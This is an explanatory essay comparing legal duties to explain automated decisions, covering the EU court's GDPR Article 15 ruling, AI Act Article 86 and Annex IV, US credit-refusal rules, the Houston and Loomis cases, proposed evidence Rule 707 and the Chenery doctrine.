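The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of decisions that software has made alone. It reasoned that the GDPR lets people contest such a decision and give their own view of it, and that they can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the organisation *actually applied* to their data.

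The organisation must describe its method so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, even if the calculations are complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A full trace of a large model's operations would fail for the same reason, even if its developer had no secrets to protect.

The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For the three-weight loan scorer, the bank might say that it used the applicant's income, payment record and time at the address, and would have approved the loan without the missed payment. The ruling doesn't specify which changes an organisation has to report, so the bank could report the effect of a change in income instead.

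The Court objected to a formula as the whole answer, but the ruling does not forbid disclosing one. For a scorer with three weights, the formula and a sentence about each weight may be the clearest explanation available.

It also dealt with the contradiction in CK's case. If the actual assessment differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had reported to her, the company has to explain the difference. Even a clear account of some other calculation would not meet the duty.

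It is less clear whether CK could check such an account. A separate part of Article 15 lets her see her own data and find errors in it, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list or say that she must be able to test the rule herself. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exception.

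A company can therefore keep its formula from an applicant, but it can't use secrecy to withhold it from a judge. This protects applicants only if somebody asks a judge or regulator to look. CK had reason to be suspicious because she had seen two conflicting results, but most people see only one.

Under the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK how it used her data, but Article 15 does not require the company to justify that use. She can contest the decision afterwards, though the Court did not say which objections should succeed.

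The duty can fall on the agency that calculates a score as well as on the company that acts on it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute, and its interpretation binds other national courts that face the same question, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services to tell its members what people can now ask about their credit scores.

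### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

CK's right covers decisions that software makes alone. If a loan officer reads a score, considers other evidence and then decides, the applicant may not have this right. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives its current text.

The article gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit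 scoring and hiring, except critical infrastructure. The duty to explain falls on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the right.

Under Article 86, a bank might say that its officer considered both the score and a new employment contract, and gave the score more weight. That would describe the decision well without explaining how the model arrived at the score. But an honest account of the system's role could show, for example, that officers follow the score in 998 cases out of 1,000. An applicant could then argue that the software is really making the decisions, and claim the GDPR right instead.

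In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lawmakers said that delays in technical standards and national supervision had made compliance harder than they expected, so they postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and most duties of the organisations that make and use such systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

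SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The amendment neither postponed Article 86 nor changed its wording, so people have formally had the right to an explanation since August. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk won't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already names credit scoring. The amending regulation doesn't settle the point, but the bank's reading seems somewhat stronger because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as on the list.

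The postponement also delays deployers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them. Until that duty applies, someone might have a right to an explanation under Article 86 without knowing that a high-risk system was involved.

Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the starting date only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their designs change. A private bank that installs a scorer in early 2027 and leaves its design alone may never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. If the bank retrains the scorer on new borrowers, every weight could change while the code stays the same, and the bank and its regulator might disagree about whether that changes the design.

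Annex IV of the Act lists the technical documents that the *provider*, the organisation that develops a high-risk system, must prepare for regulators. Two of its points bear directly on explanation:

- **Point 2(b)** covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters.
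- **Point 2(e)** covers an assessment of the human oversight that the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs.

The 2026 amendment did not change either point, but the duty to prepare these documents is in a postponed section. A provider of credit-scoring software therefore doesn't have to produce them until 2 December 2027.

Point 2(b) requires reasons as well as a description, so it comes close to the record of design choices that Selbst and Barocas recommend. It is less clear how much it requires a provider to say about internals. The word "parameters" more plausibly refers to inputs and settings than to weights. Engineers often call weights parameters, but nobody could usefully state the relevance of each of 32 billion weights. A provider might offer a circuit as evidence of a model's general logic, but Mahale's test suggests that a second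 analyst could well submit a different one.

Regulators, unlike applicants, can sometimes get more than documents. The Act lets national authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can request access through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That clause doesn't mention weights, though it seems broad enough to include them.

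### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but since the 1970s lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give a refused applicant a statement of specific reasons, or to say that the applicant can ask for one. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives lenders 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It also requires them to state the principal reasons, and a letter saying only that the applicant's score of 0.6 was too low would not be enough.

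Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders, including those that use scoring systems, must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. This applies even if the applicant may not see what a reason, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan. But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. They may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant in the loan example would learn that time at the address mattered, but not why the bank considers it.

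The commentary also allows more than one way to choose the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants. The table shows both methods applied to the loan scorer, using invented averages.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
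|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | 1.08 | None | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.48 | 0.32 |
| Years at the address | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The first method ranks the missed payment as the main reason and doesn't count income as a reason, while the second puts income first and the missed payment last. If the letter gave only the top two reasons, an applicant whose file contained another customer's missed payment would discover the error under the first method but not under the second, even though both letters would be truthful about the model. The commentary discourages lenders from giving more than four reasons, but a bank with a three-factor scorer could avoid the problem by listing all three.

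This calculation is easy because the scorer adds up separate points. In a model that combines its inputs in more complicated ways, there may be no number that belongs to income alone. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau added that lenders that use explanations that approximate a model after the fact, as LIME does, must be able to check that the approximations are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if the real one isn't listed.

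The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. In November 2025 it proposed to rewrite parts of Regulation B, chiefly to end liability for *disparate impact*, which arises when a rule that looks neutral puts some groups at a disadvantage. Neither step removed the duty to give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation, and the circulars only interpret it. A lender that can't find out why its model refused someone still can't give the reasons the law requires in its refusal letter.

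The proposal mattered more for justification. In a disparate-impact case, a lender may have to show a legitimate business need for something like the address rule, which the notice of reasons never requires it to do.

### Teachers in Houston and a sentence in Wisconsin

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have applied this rule to secret scoring systems in two well-known cases and reached different results.

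Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, software that used students' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to the students' progress. SAS, which made the software, kept the method secret. The district used the scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss, and the teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim that the teachers had been denied a fair procedure. A teacher facing dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. The teachers could not show errors in their scores because neither they nor their expert could reproduce them.

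The district did not check the scores either. It had told teachers that fixing an error in one person's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, at considerable cost, and might change everyone else's results. Even a teacher who found a mistake would therefore have had trouble getting it corrected.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if a public employer adopts secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. Secrecy could therefore stop the employer from using the software, whereas in the Austrian case it limited what the applicant could see. The ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, and the parties settled later that year. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify.

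The union also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissing anyone. It lost on that point because the constitutional test requires only that a policy be rationally related to a legitimate aim, and even a crude measure of teaching can meet that test. The district could justify using the software in general, but it could not give individual teachers what they needed to check their own results.

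The Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned COMPAS, the program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS scores in a report to the judge rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned them when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the program weighed the answers.

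The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers. Checking them could reveal a conviction that belonged to someone else, but not whether the weights were wrong, because Loomis could not see the weights. The two sides disagreed even about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said that it was a factor in the score, while the state said that COMPAS used it only to compare him with other men. The court held that using gender made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

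The court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that are enough on their own to support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must warn the judge about their weaknesses, including that the company keeps the weighting secret and that some studies suggest the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. One judge, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

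The warnings are a weak substitute for an explanation. A judge who reads that a score may be biased still doesn't know whether to adjust it, in which direction or by how much. The requirement that judges give independent reasons is more useful, because an appeal court can examine those reasons without knowing anything about COMPAS. But neither the defendant nor the appeal court can tell whether the score also influenced the judge.

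### Proposed evidence rule 707

AI output can also be used as evidence at trial. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient data and reliable methods. If an expert relies on AI, the judge can examine the AI as part of the opinion. But a party might instead present the output directly, or through a witness who only operated the system. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a proposal to close this gap, Rule 707, which would apply the same reliability standards to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

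In the latest draft, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Under a draft note to the rule, courts should usually find an AI method unreliable if nobody can explain its results, but an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and presenting validation studies.

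The draft note therefore accepts the kind of evidence that London would accept in medicine, a record of tested performance instead of a known mechanism. It asks whether the system was tested in conditions similar to those of the case, and whether the training data represent the relevant population. These questions address the main weakness of relying on a record. The note's technical account is less careful. It says a system may become inexplicable because the machine has learned to program itself, which misdescribes ordinary training.

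Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee first voted 8–1 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department opposed, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics said it would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that the cost of technical experts would favour wealthy parties. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to move it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that no version could take effect for more than three years. At expert panels on 15 October, speakers struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing"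 the project by early November.

AI is hard to define. The May draft covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This would include the loan scorer and probably BOSCO, whose rules a programmer can read line by line. Under this definition, a court could require expert testimony even for a sum that anyone can check with a calculator.

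Even if the rule took effect, it would not help a defendant like Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply at sentencing.

### When the stated reason must be the real one

American administrative law has a stricter rule, under which a court can generally uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganisation, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. The SEC said that earlier court decisions about managers' duties required this, but the Supreme Court found that they did not. In court, the SEC also defended its order as a product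 of its experience with reorganisations. That might have been a good reason, but the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground and sent the case back.

The SEC then reached the same result, this time relying on its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. The managers' outcome stayed the same, but the rule made the agency that Congress had put in charge give its own reason and take responsibility for it, instead of letting its lawyers supply one later. In appeals between courts, by contrast, a higher court can usually uphold a correct judgment for reasons that the lower court never gave.

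Suppose a federal agency that lends to farmers uses a scoring model, and its letter refusing one farmer a loan gives low income as the reason. The farmer appeals and shows that the agency misread its own income rule. The agency's lawyers reply that the farmer's recent move would also have justified refusing. Under *Chenery*, the court can't uphold the refusal on that ground, even if it is a sensible one.

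Suppose the letter's reason is legally sound but played no part in the decision. An official chose "low income" from a menu, while the model had refused the farmer because of the recent move. *Chenery* by itself only holds agencies to the reasons they state, and courts seldom investigate what was in an official's mind. But they don't have to accept an invented reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the government's plan to add a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the stated reason, enforcing voting rights, was contrived.

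How the model works becomes legally relevant for this farmer. The agency's engineers can change the income in the file and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal at every income, but becomes an approval when they remove the recent move, the letter gave the wrong reason. This test requires only access to the model, so the farmer would seldom need an explanation of its circuits. One might matter if the model had inferred something that isn't in the file, such as the farmer's health, and used it.

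The other laws also require the stated ground to match the real one, though less strictly. Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure it actually applied, and American lenders have to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. *Loomis* is more lenient. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin court took that into account. *Chenery* did not apply, because a sentencing court isn't an agency. Under the reasoning in *Chenery*, though, a court could not have upheld an agency's decision on the strength of a later assurance that other grounds would have been enough.

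The table compares what these rules require.

| Rule | Who must explain | What they must say | Must they disclose code or weights? | Must they also justify the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (in force) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | Which personal data it used and how, in plain terms | Usually not to the person; an authority or court can see protected details | No, but the person can contest it |
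| AI Act, Article 86 (since August 2026, perhaps without effect until December 2027) | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | No |
| AI Act, Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) (from December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring) | The provider, to regulators | General logic, design choices, and measures for oversight and interpretation | Not under these points; regulators can sometimes demand source code | Design choices need reasons, but individual decisions don't |
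| US credit rules (in force) | The lender | The specific, actual main reasons for refusal | No | Not in the notice |
| *Houston* (2017 trial-court ruling, later settled) | The public employer | Enough for teachers to find errors in their scores | No, but the employer may have to stop using the scores | Yes, but a rational link to a legitimate aim is enough |
| *Loomis* (in force in Wisconsin) | The sentencing judge | Reasons for the sentence other than the score | No | Yes, on grounds independent of the score |
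| Proposed Rule 707 (not in force) | The party offering AI output as evidence | How the system reliably produced it, usually through an expert | No fixed requirement, but the court considers how much access the other side had | They must show that the output is reliable |
| *Chenery* (in force) | The federal agency | The grounds on which it acted | No | Yes, on those grounds only |
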